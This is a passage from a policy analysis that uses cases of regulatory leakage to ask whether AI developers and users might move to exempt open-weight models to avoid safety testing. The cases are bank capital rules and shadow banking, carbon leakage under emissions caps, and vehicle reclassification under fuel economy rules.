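Harm can shift to exempt models even if every developer releases its models as before, because users can switch models. Similarly, a carbon price raises costs for the firms it covers, and exempt competitors take some of their sales. Ritz found that, under fairly weak assumptions, competitors pick up more than half of the output that covered firms give up. The share is larger in more competitive markets and can be much smaller when the products are very different.

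The price effect should be weaker for AI than for steel. A carbon price adds to the cost of every tonne of steel, but a developer pays for a test once per model, so it has little reason to charge more for each request. Delay matters more than the cost of testing, but customers waiting for a new closed model can usually keep using the old one. Even if some ordinary businesses switched to an open-weight model to save money, they would add almost no danger.

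Attackers are the users whose switching matters. If testing leads a developer to strengthen its safeguards, some of the attackers it blocks will turn to an open-weight model. If half of the prevented harm happens anyway as a result, the 20% reduction becomes 10%, and with k = 3 the limit on switching falls from 9% to under 5%. If a quarter of developers also withdrew, it would be below 4%. There seem to be no data on how many blocked attackers change models. Many careful criminals may already use open-weight models, in which case the tests of closed models never affected them. Those who switch would usually get a model some months behind the one that blocked them, so some of the harm would still be prevented.

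## What happened when lending rules bound banks but not other lenders?

Lending has tested the switching condition for decades, because capital rules bind banks but many other companies can also make loans. Shadow banks do a bank's work without taking insured deposits or following those rules. Economists have studied three episodes: the commercial-paper conduits that banks set up before 2007, the US mortgage market after 2008, and the 2013 US guidance on risky company loans. Lending moved each time, and regulation was an important cause, but the risk did not always move with the loans.

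### What capital rules cost a bank

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other borrowing, and the rest with its shareholders' money, called capital. Shareholders take losses first, so capital protects depositors and the public insurance behind them. The rules have required capital of roughly 8% of an ordinary company loan. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, and Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, assume the difference is 5 percentage points a year. On a $100 loan, $8 of capital then costs the bank about 40 cents a year more than $8 of borrowed money (5% of $8). A lender outside the rules can borrow that $8 too, charge the customer 0.4 percentage points less, and make the same profit.

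The capital a bank needs also depends on the kind of loan it makes. The rules multiply each loan by a risk weight before they apply the 8%. An ordinary $100 company loan has a weight of 100% and needs the full $8. A loan of the same size with a weight of 20% needs only $1.60, and the extra cost falls to 8 cents. A bank can therefore save capital by shifting to loans with lower weights while remaining a bank.

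Nonbank lenders have disadvantages too. Without insured deposits, they usually pay more to borrow, and their creditors may demand that they hold more capital than a regulator would.

### Conduits that kept the risk in the bank

Before 2007, many banks avoided the capital charge on loans whose risk they kept. A bank set up a separate company, called a conduit, which bought mortgage securities, company loans and similar assets, typically with three to five years to run. The conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, which is short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. When the paper fell due, usually within 30 days, the conduit sold more. The amount of this paper outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

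Investors trusted the paper because the bank guaranteed it, and the wording of the guarantee determined how much capital the bank needed. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, so regulators required the full 8%. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay them unless the assets had already defaulted. American regulators at first required no capital for liquidity guarantees, and from 2004 required a tenth of the full amount.

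Banks then defined default so that investors could nearly always get their money back before the assets met the definition. A typical definition relied on a slow signal, such as a credit downgrade or a rising rate of missed payments, while half the paper outstanding fell due within 28 days. The liquidity guarantee therefore gave investors almost the same protection as the other guarantee, but required the bank to hold at least 90% less capital.

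Acharya and his co-authors had good evidence that this capital saving was the motive. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored about three-quarters of the commercial paper and mainly used liquidity guarantees. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less capital relative to their total assets used more liquidity guarantees, but they did not use more credit guarantees, which saved no capital. If they had simply wanted to invest more, they would probably have used more of both.

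The timing of conduits' growth also fits this explanation. Growth stalled in late 2001, when the American accounting standards board began reviewing conduits after the collapse of the energy company Enron. It resumed in late 2004, after regulators had confirmed the lower capital charge. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on a bank's own books, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but a bank that had to hold full capital would have lost money on a conduit, because conduits earned banks about 0.1% of assets a year and full capital would have cost 0.4%.

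Changing the legal form cost very little. When new accounting rules would have put conduits back on their books, American banks kept the assets off by selling outsiders a small slice of the expected losses, worth about 0.1% of the assets by one estimate. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped buying conduit paper. By December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. The banks had to honour their guarantees, so only 2.5% of the paper defaulted, according to Acharya and colleagues. They estimate that the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, while outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. Germany's Sachsen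 Landesbank, whose conduits were very large for its size, needed a rescue within eight days of the freeze.

The banks still held nearly all the risk, so this was pure regulatory arbitrage. A regulator who looked only at official capital ratios would have missed most of it, because the conduits kept those ratios stable while the banks took on more risk.

### Mortgages after 2008

Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015. Fintech lenders, which take applications online, grew especially fast. But regulators tightened the rules on banks while online lending was improving, so national figures can't show which change mattered more.

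Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, used differences between places to separate the two causes. They studied four burdens that weighed more heavily on banks in some areas than in others:

- higher capital requirements;
- the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which let a company collect borrowers' payments for a fee;
- lawsuits over mortgages;
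- the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved its savings banks to a different supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

In the data, banks retreated most where each of these four burdens was heaviest. Better technology is unlikely to explain that difference, because online lenders can offer much the same software everywhere. Shadow banks replaced only part of the lending that banks gave up.

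To get from local differences to national estimates, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market. In the model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%. The figures in an earlier draft were up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*, so the exact split is uncertain, but regulation is the larger cause in both versions.

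The technology share is evidence that arbitrage was not the only cause. Fintech lenders charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders did, or about $450 a year more on a $300,000 loan. They seem to have attracted borrowers with better service rather than lower rates, and would probably have won some of them even without new bank rules.

Shadow banks were also limited by what they could sell, because few could afford to hold a mortgage for decades without deposits. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that shadow banks replaced ordinary banks in making loans that are easy to sell, but were much less able to make loans that the lender has to keep. Fintech lenders depended almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support the market for standard mortgages. The public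 therefore still carried some of the risk of lending that had moved out of banks.

### The leveraged lending guidance of 2013

In March 2013 three American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued joint guidance on leveraged loans. These are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, often because a private equity firm has borrowed to buy them. The regulators warned that total debt above six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) "raises concerns for most industries". A company that earned $50 million a year could owe up to $300 million without exceeding that level.

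The guidance was formally non-binding, so it resembles a voluntary testing regime more closely than the other two cases do. Banks still had reasons to follow it. According to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, a bank that made a loan outside the guidance risked criticism from its examiners and possibly a lower supervisory rating, even if it planned to sell the whole loan to other investors. Another law firm, Winston & Strawn, reports in *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2025) that lawyers doubted whether the agencies could enforce the guidance, but that it strongly shaped banks' internal credit policies.

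#### Banks responded when supervisors pressed

The guidance had little effect at first. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that banks cut back only after supervisors clarified the guidance by publishing answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014. Regulated banks' share of new term loans to riskier companies then fell notably. The guidance mainly affected large banks under close supervision.

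Both findings suggest that supervisory pressure mattered more than the published text, which had applied unchanged since March 2013 and covered smaller banks too. The findings also make other explanations less likely. Low interest rates and the growth of private equity would have changed the whole market for risky loans, but they don't easily explain why closely supervised banks in particular retreated, or why they did so after the clarifications.

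#### Nonbanks took over the loans and borrowed from banks

Leveraged lending then moved to lenders outside the guidance. This leakage doesn't show that total risk rose. For total risk to rise, nonbanks would have had to make more loans than the banks gave up, make worse ones, or be less able to absorb the losses. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. So the guidance may have changed who held the risky loans more than how risky the loans were.

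The researchers did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for their growing leveraged lending, though a lender can use borrowed money for many purposes. If that explanation is right, a bank that turned down a risky company could still lend to the fund that accepted it. The bank would be safer than if it had lent to the company directly, since the fund's investors would take the first losses, but it would still lose money if the losses were large enough. The regulators had wanted to reduce banks' exposure to these companies, and part of that exposure would have returned through loans to nonbanks, which the guidance did not control.

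#### The withdrawal in 2025

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025 and gave the shift of lending to nonbanks as one reason. In their joint statement (OCC, 2025), the agencies called the guidance "overly restrictive" and said it had caused a significant fall in banks' share of leveraged lending and significant growth in nonbanks' share, pushing the business "outside of the regulatory perimeter". They also complained that the guidance had covered some loans to financially strong companies.

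The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had also found that the guidance counted as a rule, so the agencies should have submitted it to Congress, which they never did. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports a complaint that examiners kept enforcing it after that finding.

The agencies had an interest in this account, since it justified the lighter approach they wanted. But its central claim agrees with the earlier research, and White & Case cite a judgment in a Federal Reserve staff publication that the guidance "likely contributed" to banks' lower share of corporate loans, especially the riskiest ones. The account is weaker on how much the guidance contributed, because it includes no other cause.

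Banks may now write their own definition of a leveraged loan. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, says examiners will check how banks judge borrowers, rate the risk of their loans and set money aside for losses. Under the joint statement, a bank's own limits should include indirect exposure, such as loans to funds that lend to indebted companies. This covers the route Kim and colleagues had identified but leaves much of the detail to each bank.

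The Federal Reserve had not announced its own withdrawal of the guidance when White & Case wrote, some time after May 2026. The firm thinks it is unclear how much business banks can win back. Nonbank lenders had more than a decade to raise money and build relationships with private equity firms, and they now often let borrowers take on more debt than the guidance tolerated. If banks win back little, the guidance may never have been the main reason lending moved to nonbanks, or it may have caused the move while other reasons keep the lending there.

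### Private credit and the lenders with more capital

Most of these loans are private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. Private credit had grown to about $1.7 trillion by 2023. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024; revised February 2026) found that the funds hold far more capital than banks. The paper tested the usual explanation for private credit's growth, which is that banks had to hold more capital after the financial crisis and funds could hold less.

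Chernenko and his co-authors studied business development companies, a type of fund that must publish its holdings. These funds hold about a fifth of the industry's assets. Under bank rules, the median fund had capital equal to 36% of its risk-weighted assets. The researchers also put the funds through a simulated recession based on the Federal Reserve's test for banks. The funds' average capital ratio stayed above 30%, while the average bank in the 2024 test ended with 9.9%. These figures don't fit the simple account that lending flows to whoever can operate with the least capital.

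Capital rules may still have encouraged private credit to grow by making it attractive for banks to lend to private credit funds. A direct loan to a mid-sized company has a risk weight of 100%. A loan to a fund, secured on a larger pool of such loans, can qualify for 20%. In recent years the company loans paid about 6.5 percentage points above the bank's benchmark cost of money, and loans to funds about 2.65.

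| Bank lends $100 to | Risk weight | Capital at 8% | Margin per year | Margin per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized company | 100% | $8.00 | $6.50 | $0.81 |
| A private credit fund | 20% | $1.60 | $2.65 | $1.66 |

The loan to the fund earns less than half as much, but about twice as much per dollar of capital. These margins exclude loan losses and running costs, both of which Chernenko and colleagues expect to be lower on loans to funds. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called this a "perverse incentive" in a May 2026 speech quoted by White & Case.

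Some banks also run private credit funds, even though they could fund the same loans more cheaply from their own balance sheets. Chernenko and colleagues suggest that funds pay less tax and avoid the cost of managing risky loans under several bank supervisors. They calculate that a fund paying 0.5 to 1 percentage points more for its money than the bank does needs running costs 0.03 to 0.43 points lower to be more profitable. That is plausible, since a fund's running costs are about 1.38% of its loans. If the fund pays 1.55 points more, its running costs have to be at least 0.87 points lower, which is harder to believe. In that case, the leveraged lending guidance might help explain why banks use funds, or investors might be paying the funds too much in fees.

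Supervision may therefore have driven more of this movement than the capital requirement did. Private credit also attracts borrowers for reasons that have little to do with bank rules. A single fund can decide quickly, keep the company's finances confidential and agree to delay interest payments if the company gets into trouble. Bowman said that business development companies made most of their loans at 4 percentage points or more above the benchmark rate, while large banks made most of theirs at 2 points or less. The funds' borrowers are riskier, which accounts for some of the difference, but the funds did not win this business by charging lower rates.

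A September 2025 study by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation found that companies that borrow from private credit are also more likely to borrow from banks. The hedge fund lobby group MFA promotes the study in *New study finds private credit complements bank lending* and concludes that private credit's growth reflects "market expansion, not risk migration". But the finding is compatible with migration. A company can keep a bank credit line for everyday needs and take its risky long-term loan from a fund, in which case the riskiest part of its borrowing would still have moved.

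### Who would pay for the losses

Some of this movement may have made the public safer. When a bank fails, the deposit insurer and sometimes the taxpayer bear part of the cost. A private credit fund typically lends money that institutional investors have agreed to leave in place for years, so they can't all demand it back at once as the buyers of conduit paper did. Bowman argued that some nonbank lending is riskier and better kept out of regulated banks.

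The terms of bank loans to funds support this view up to a point. A bank will typically lend a fund about $65 against $100 of the safest kind of company loan, so the loans would have to lose more than a third of their value before the bank lost anything. By contrast, a bank that guaranteed a conduit was liable for almost all the losses. A regulator who saw only that loans had moved off banks' books could not have told these two cases apart.

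Officials still know too little about the connections between banks and private credit to be sure how much risk they pose. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade, but that information about the market was limited (Volkova, 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). On 1 October 2026 Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, though officials needed more information (Volkova, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Four days later, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* that the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued their private-credit loans.

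Regulators are also trying to reduce the incentive. In March 2026 they proposed a package that would lower the risk weight on some loans to financially strong companies from 100% to 65%, making direct lending more attractive. But it would also lower the minimum weights for certain securitizations, which include many loans to funds. Experts quoted in Volkova's *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (2026) think the package could encourage banks to finance more private credit. White & Case doubts that it would bring much of the riskier lending back to banks, because most private credit borrowers are too weak financially to qualify for the lowest weights.

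### What made the shifts large or small

How much banks saved is a poor guide to how much lending moved. Conduits saved banks less than half a percentage point a year, yet grew by $650 billion in three and a half years. They could grow so fast because a bank only had to change the legal owner of the assets and the wording of a guarantee. Borrowers did not have to find a new lender, and investors could rely on the bank's guarantee.

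In mortgages and leveraged loans, borrowers had to go to a different company to avoid the bank rules, so the shift away from banks depended on whether that company offered something they wanted and could fund the loans. Shadow banks expanded in mortgages that they could sell quickly but were constrained in the rest. Private credit funds could raise money from investors seeking higher returns when interest rates were low, and from the banks themselves.

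The leveraged lending guidance shifted little business from banks to other lenders while banks could treat it as advice. It shifted much more once supervisors put pressure on banks by making clear what they expected.

Spain and Portugal prevented the shift into conduits by requiring the banks that guaranteed them, which they already supervised, to hold capital against the guarantees. They did not regulate the conduits' investors or ban the structure. American officials are now trying something similar with private credit. The Federal Reserve plans to make the largest banks report the assets, income and debt levels of the nonbanks they lend to, which would give it information about lenders it does not supervise. This approach works only while the exempt lender still depends on a regulated one.

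## What happened when emissions rules covered some producers and not others?

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant emits it, so economists can add up emissions from plants a rule covers and plants it doesn't, and calculate how much of the reduction leaked, meaning it was offset by increases at uncovered plants. Their estimates vary widely. Studies of European manufacturing found little or no leakage. When north-eastern US states capped power-plant emissions, about half the reduction leaked. After California introduced its cap, some firms with plants there emitted more in total than before.

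### A worked leakage rate

Suppose a region caps emissions, and its coal plants respond by generating 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) less electricity. They emit 1 ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so emissions inside the region fall by 10 tons. Plants outside the cap replace 8 of those MWh, and customers use 2 MWh less because power costs more.

If the outside plants burn gas and emit 0.4 tons per MWh, emissions outside rise by 3.2 tons. The leakage rate is 3.2/10, or 32%. If they burn the same coal, it is 80%. If they burn dirtier coal and emit 1.3 tons per MWh, emissions outside rise by 10.4 tons, the rate is 104%, and the cap has made things worse. In each case,

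leakage rate = share of lost output replaced × (outside emissions per MWh ÷ inside emissions per MWh).

This formula assumes that the capped plants cut emissions only by producing less. If they also install equipment that cuts another 6 tons, their total reduction is 16 tons, and the leakage rate with gas falls to 20%.

### Power plants in the north-eastern states

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon dioxide from power plants in several north-eastern states since January 2009. Each plant of 25 megawatts or more needs a permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emits. Pennsylvania and Ohio were outside the cap but could easily send electricity to the states inside it.

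*Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal-fired generation fell in the capped states and that efficient gas plants in the surrounding region generated more, even though complying with the cap cost little. An earlier version, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), reports that gas plants' output as a share of their capacity rose by 12 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 6 in Ohio, while that of coal plants in the capped states fell by 10.

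Gas was also becoming much cheaper in those years, which would have favoured gas plants even without a cap, so the researchers controlled for fuel prices and compared the plants with others elsewhere. They also found that Pennsylvania and Ohio sent more power to the capped region relative to other places.

According to Stump (2025), in *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage*, Fell and Maniloff calculated that emissions fell by 8.8 million tons inside the cap and rose by 4.5 million tons in Pennsylvania and Ohio. That is a leakage rate of 51% and a net reduction of 4.3 million tons. The 2015 version of their study put the rate at a quarter to a third, so the figure is sensitive to the method. In that version, they argued that some of the leakage was useful. Gas plants outside the cap were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced, so buying power from them lowered the two regions'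 combined emissions by a further 3% to 5%.

Other evidence is mixed. Munasib compared the RGGI states with a weighted combination of other states and found lower emissions from coal power and some leakage to neighbours, but no fall in the power sector's overall emissions. By contrast, RGGI's own monitoring found that emissions from uncapped plants serving the region were 4.6% lower in 2015–2017 than in 2006–2008. That drop doesn't rule out leakage, because we don't know what those emissions would have been without the cap, and cheap gas would have reduced them anyway.

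Simulations of Pennsylvania suggest much more leakage. The Penn State Center for Energy Law and Policy (2021) estimated that increases elsewhere would offset 86% of the state's reductions if it joined RGGI. PJM (2025), which runs the grid Pennsylvania shares with its neighbours, simulated a similar carbon cost. In that simulation, Pennsylvania's emissions fell by 52% and its net electricity exports by almost two-thirds, but emissions across the grid stayed roughly flat because similar fossil-fuel plants in other states supplied the missing power. The original RGGI states had replaced coal with cleaner gas, which would explain why their leakage rate was lower.

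Pennsylvania joined the northeastern climate pact in 2022, but its courts kept it from taking part, and it has since decided to leave, according to Bloomberg Government's *Northeastern Climate Pact's Growth Stalls as Pennsylvania Exits*.

### Firms that moved emissions out of California

California began capping emissions from industrial plants in 2013. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed firms across the United States from 2010 to 2015. They sorted the firms by how easily each could raise money, using financial data from before 2009 so that the cap could not have affected the sorting.

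Firms short of finance cut emissions from their California plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. They increased emissions at those other plants by 29% relative to similar firms with no plants in California. Stricter controls for industry trends lowered these estimates to 28% and 18%. Firms with easy access to money made no measurable change in California or elsewhere. The version published in 2022 keeps the main figures, according to the Cato Institute's *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, a summary by the same researchers.

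Limited funds can explain why poorer firms moved and richer ones did not. Suppose a California plant would make a $10 million profit if run fully, and a Texas plant would make $8 million. If the cap reduces the California profit to $7 million, a firm with enough money to run both plants fully will still do so, since both are profitable. A firm that can afford to run only one fully will switch from California to Texas.

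The cap had this effect even though it cost the affected firms only about $12 a ton, equivalent to a 4% rise in their interest payments. Firms short of finance tended to have spare capacity, and they shifted production mainly to plants that did the same job in other states, without buying more plants there.

Bartram and colleagues found that these firms' total emissions rose by as much as 21%, so their leakage rate was above 100%. One reason may be that production was cheaper outside California, so a firm that moved could afford to produce more.

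This doesn't mean that California's whole programme failed, because the main analysis left out power companies and only 70 of the 511 firms had plants both in California and elsewhere. The evidence for increases in other states is also weaker than the evidence for cuts in California, because the increases were statistically significant for only three of the six individual measures of access to finance. But the researchers found no similar shift when they pretended that the rule had applied in Texas or Louisiana, so a nationwide trend is unlikely to explain the result.

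### A simulated carbon price for cement

A plant owner can shift production to an existing plant within months, but deciding whether to replace an old one takes years. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan simulated these slower decisions in the US cement industry in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2016. They used data from 1980 to 2006 to estimate what it costs to run, expand, open or close a plant, then simulated 30 years with carbon prices of $5 to $65 a ton.

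When each plant's capacity was held fixed, a carbon price below $15 hardly affected the price of cement, because many plants were already running at full capacity and doing so remained profitable. When owners could also shrink or close plants, even low carbon prices raised cement prices because firms invested less. Imports replaced some of the lost output. A study that covers only the first few years of a rule could therefore miss much of the leakage.

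Leakage also depended on location, because cement is heavy and costly to move overland. In 2006 imports supplied 65% of the cement in the Seattle market and none in Denver, so a carbon price could push production for Seattle abroad but hardly any of the production for Denver.

These are simulations, and the highest prices are far outside the industry's experience. A price of $60 would roughly double the average plant's operating cost per ton. Fowlie and colleagues also assumed that every extra ton of imports meant an extra ton of foreign production. If foreign producers instead diverted cement from other customers, the simulations overstate leakage.

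### Little leakage from European manufacturing

The EU Emissions Trading System has required power plants and factories to hold permits since 2005. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, tested whether the carbon price was shifting business from European factories to foreign ones, measuring both the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted to make them. If it was, imports should have grown most in the sectors where carbon cost most. They found no evidence of this.

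In preliminary results, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* puts the cost of the carbon in a product at anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of its price, which is enough variation for an effect to show. Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner reached a similar conclusion by studying individual firms. According to Stump, they found a significant fall in emissions and little sign of leakage, because firms responded to the carbon price by investing in cleaner technology.

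Theoretical models had predicted much more leakage than studies measured. Ritz calculated illustrative leakage rates of 25% to 30% or higher for European steel, unless firms became more efficient. Cameron (2023) describes the same contrast across the research, but notes that no one had measured the effect of a stringent policy.

Sector-wide figures may also hide movement by a few firms. In the California data, a graph of all firms with plants both inside and outside the state shows no visible change after 2013. The shift is clear only when the firms are grouped by their access to finance.

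### Why the results differ

| Rule | How production could move | Carbon price | Permits | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern power cap | Over a shared grid | Low | Mostly auctioned | About 51%; earlier estimate 25–33% |
| California's industrial cap | To a firm's own underused plants | About $12 a ton | Partly free | Over 100% for firms short of finance; none found for others |
| Simulated US cement rules | Through imports, mainly near coasts | $5–65 a ton | Varied in the simulation | Highest when firms paid for every permit |
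| EU system, manufacturing | Through imports | Low for many years | Largely free | None or little found |

A low carbon price partly explains the result in Europe. The average carbon price at aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries was only $1.40 a ton in 2015 and $11 by the end of 2021, according to *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*. But electricity generation still moved out of the north-eastern states, where the price was also low. Regulators there had arguably issued too many permits until 2014, when they cut the cap from 165 million to 91 million.

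How easily production can move seems to explain that difference better. Electricity from Pennsylvania is the same as electricity from New York, and the grid can switch between them without the customer noticing. A California firm with an underused refinery in Texas could shift production almost as easily. A European manufacturer would often have had to build a factory abroad, which makes little sense if the aim is to avoid a small charge.

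Free permits also protected European industry. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing policies?* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these permits, along with low prices, may be one reason earlier studies found so little leakage. The EU gave free permits to sectors with high carbon costs, heavy foreign trade, or both. By the end of 2009, these made up 60% of manufacturing and mining sectors and produced 95% of the emissions, according to the consultancy CE Delft (2021).

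The European results are therefore good evidence that a cheap rule with generous protection causes little production to move, but much weaker evidence about a costly rule without that protection. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2026), expects the risk of leakage to grow as carbon prices rise and governments give out fewer free permits.

### Cars that became light trucks

These emissions rules exempted producers in other places, whereas an exemption for open-weight models applies to a type of product. A company can therefore qualify by changing what it makes. American fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a similar choice.

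A 1975 law required each manufacturer's new vehicles to reach a minimum average fuel economy. The standard was lower for light trucks than for cars. At first, light trucks were mostly pickups and vans, many of them used for work. From 1996 to 2004, the standard was 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks.

Suppose a manufacturer had a family vehicle that did 24 miles per gallon. Counting it as a car would pull the manufacturer's car average down towards a violation. Counting it as a truck instead would raise the truck average and leave room to sell a heavier pickup, without changing how much fuel the vehicle burned.

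Some manufacturers engaged in regulatory arbitrage, making modest design changes so that their vehicles would count as light trucks and face a looser standard. Chrysler's PT Cruiser looked like a small retro car, but it counted as a light truck because its rear seats came out to leave a flat cargo floor. Subaru raised the Outback's ground clearance for the 2005 model year, which moved it from the car category to the truck category.

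Light trucks' share of new vehicles grew from about a fifth in 1975 to about half by 2004. The looser standard probably contributed, since it made trucks cheaper to sell than cars of similar fuel economy, but it is hard to tell how much from market share alone because other factors also favored trucks. Fuel was cheap for most of the 1990s, and many families preferred minivans and sport utility vehicles. A 25% tariff protected American manufacturers from imported pickups, and a federal tax on vehicles with poor fuel economy applied only to cars.

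Regulators later narrowed the gap. From the 2011 model year, they counted many small two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars. They also based each vehicle's target on its footprint, the area between its wheels. These changes removed some of the incentive to classify cars as trucks, but a manufacturer could get an easier target by making a vehicle bigger. In 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing the standards to zero, so manufacturers now have little reason to redesign vehicles to qualify for easier targets.

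### Free permits tied to output

Every government that has set up an emissions trading system has included some protection against leakage, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments interested in carbon markets. The usual protection is free permits, and their effect depends on what a firm must do to keep receiving them.

If a factory gets a fixed number of emissions permits whatever it does, it can produce less, sell the permits it no longer needs, and let foreign competitors take its customers. A regulator can prevent this by tying the number of permits to output, so that a factory gets fewer if it produces less. California uses this method, which the state's carbon market advisory committee describes as a production subsidy (IEMAC 2022).

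Fowlie and colleagues simulated free permits covering 0.716 tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of clinker, the main ingredient of cement. At a carbon price of $45, the costs per ton of clinker would be:

| Plant | Emissions per ton of clinker | Cost if it buys every permit | Cost with free permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older wet-process kiln | 1.16 tons | $52.20 | $19.98 |
| Most efficient kiln | 0.81 tons | $36.45 | $4.23 |

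The free permits cover 62% of the older kiln's emissions cost and almost 90% of the newer one's, so both are much less likely to lose business to imports. Each kiln still saves $45 for every ton of emissions it avoids, because its free permits depend on how much clinker it makes, not how much it emits.

In the simulations, this method greatly reduced leakage. But it also kept cement cheaper than if firms had paid for every permit, so buyers had less reason to cut back on it, and domestic emissions fell less.

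Regulators can also give industries too much protection. Several studies that Cameron lists found that the EU's method for identifying vulnerable industries overstated their risk. In *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, Fowlie and Reguant (2022) try to set the subsidy more precisely, so that it doesn't go to industries that wouldn't move anyway. They use differences in American energy prices as a stand-in for a carbon price to estimate how much each industry would lose to unregulated competitors.

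### The EU's border charge

The other remedy is to charge imports the same carbon price as domestic goods. In the cement simulations, this led foreign producers to sell less to the United States than they would have with no carbon rule at all, so the leakage rate was negative. The result depends partly on an assumption that foreign producers passed their whole carbon cost on to buyers while American producers absorbed some of theirs.

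A border charge also made a higher carbon price worthwhile. If each ton of emissions did $55 of damage and firms bought all their permits, the best carbon price for coastal cement markets was $5 without a border charge and $30 with one. Both figures are below $55 partly because cement markets have few sellers, and a carbon price gives those that remain more power to raise prices.

Governments were slow to put carbon charges on imports because lawyers had long thought that such charges broke world trade rules. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism began in October 2023, but at first importers only had to report emissions. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026 to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have to buy certificates at a price tied to that of EU permits, and the EU is phasing out free permits for the same industries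 by 2034.

Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year of most of these goods are exempt. The exemption covers most importers but very little of the emissions, because a few large companies bring in nearly all the material. EU rules allow officials to act against importers that try to stay under the limit by splitting their purchases among several companies.

No one has yet measured the charge's leakage rate. Certificates for 2026 imports do not go on sale until February 2027, so importers have not yet paid what they owe for this year. Any change in trade during 2026 could reflect stockpiling before the charge began, caution about its eventual cost, or a lasting change of supplier. Global Cement's *Carbon borders and cement trade* says the charge is turning into a tool of trade policy and industrial protection, which would make it harder to tell whether a fall in imports had reduced emissions.

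A foreign producer can also avoid much of the charge without becoming cleaner. If it owns one clean steel plant and one dirty one, it can send the clean plant's steel to Europe and sell the dirty plant's steel elsewhere. Europe's imports would look cleaner, but the two plants would emit as much as before. Officials would have to look at everything the producer makes, including what it sells outside the EU, to detect this.

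## Do AI developers behave like the lenders and producers in those cases?

Nobody has shown that an AI developer published a model's weights to avoid an American test. Meta made the clearest change of direction when it returned to open weights six days after officials described the exemption, but it had begun arguing for open models before then. The record covers only four months, and the companies with the most reason to avoid the tests would also lose the most by publishing their weights. If developers do start using the exemption to avoid tests, they will probably do it by releasing an open model alongside a closed one.

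### Meta's turn away from open weights and back

Meta became the best-known American publisher of weights through its Llama models, first released in February 2023. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He also had a business reason. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* reports his argument that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as saying that, with so much competition, publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". Meta's G in the switching condition, the profit it gave up by publishing, was close to zero.

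G rose when Meta decided to sell access. It hired a new research team and began to prioritize proprietary models it could charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. Meta later released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* reports that offering developers access in a private preview put Meta in a position to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

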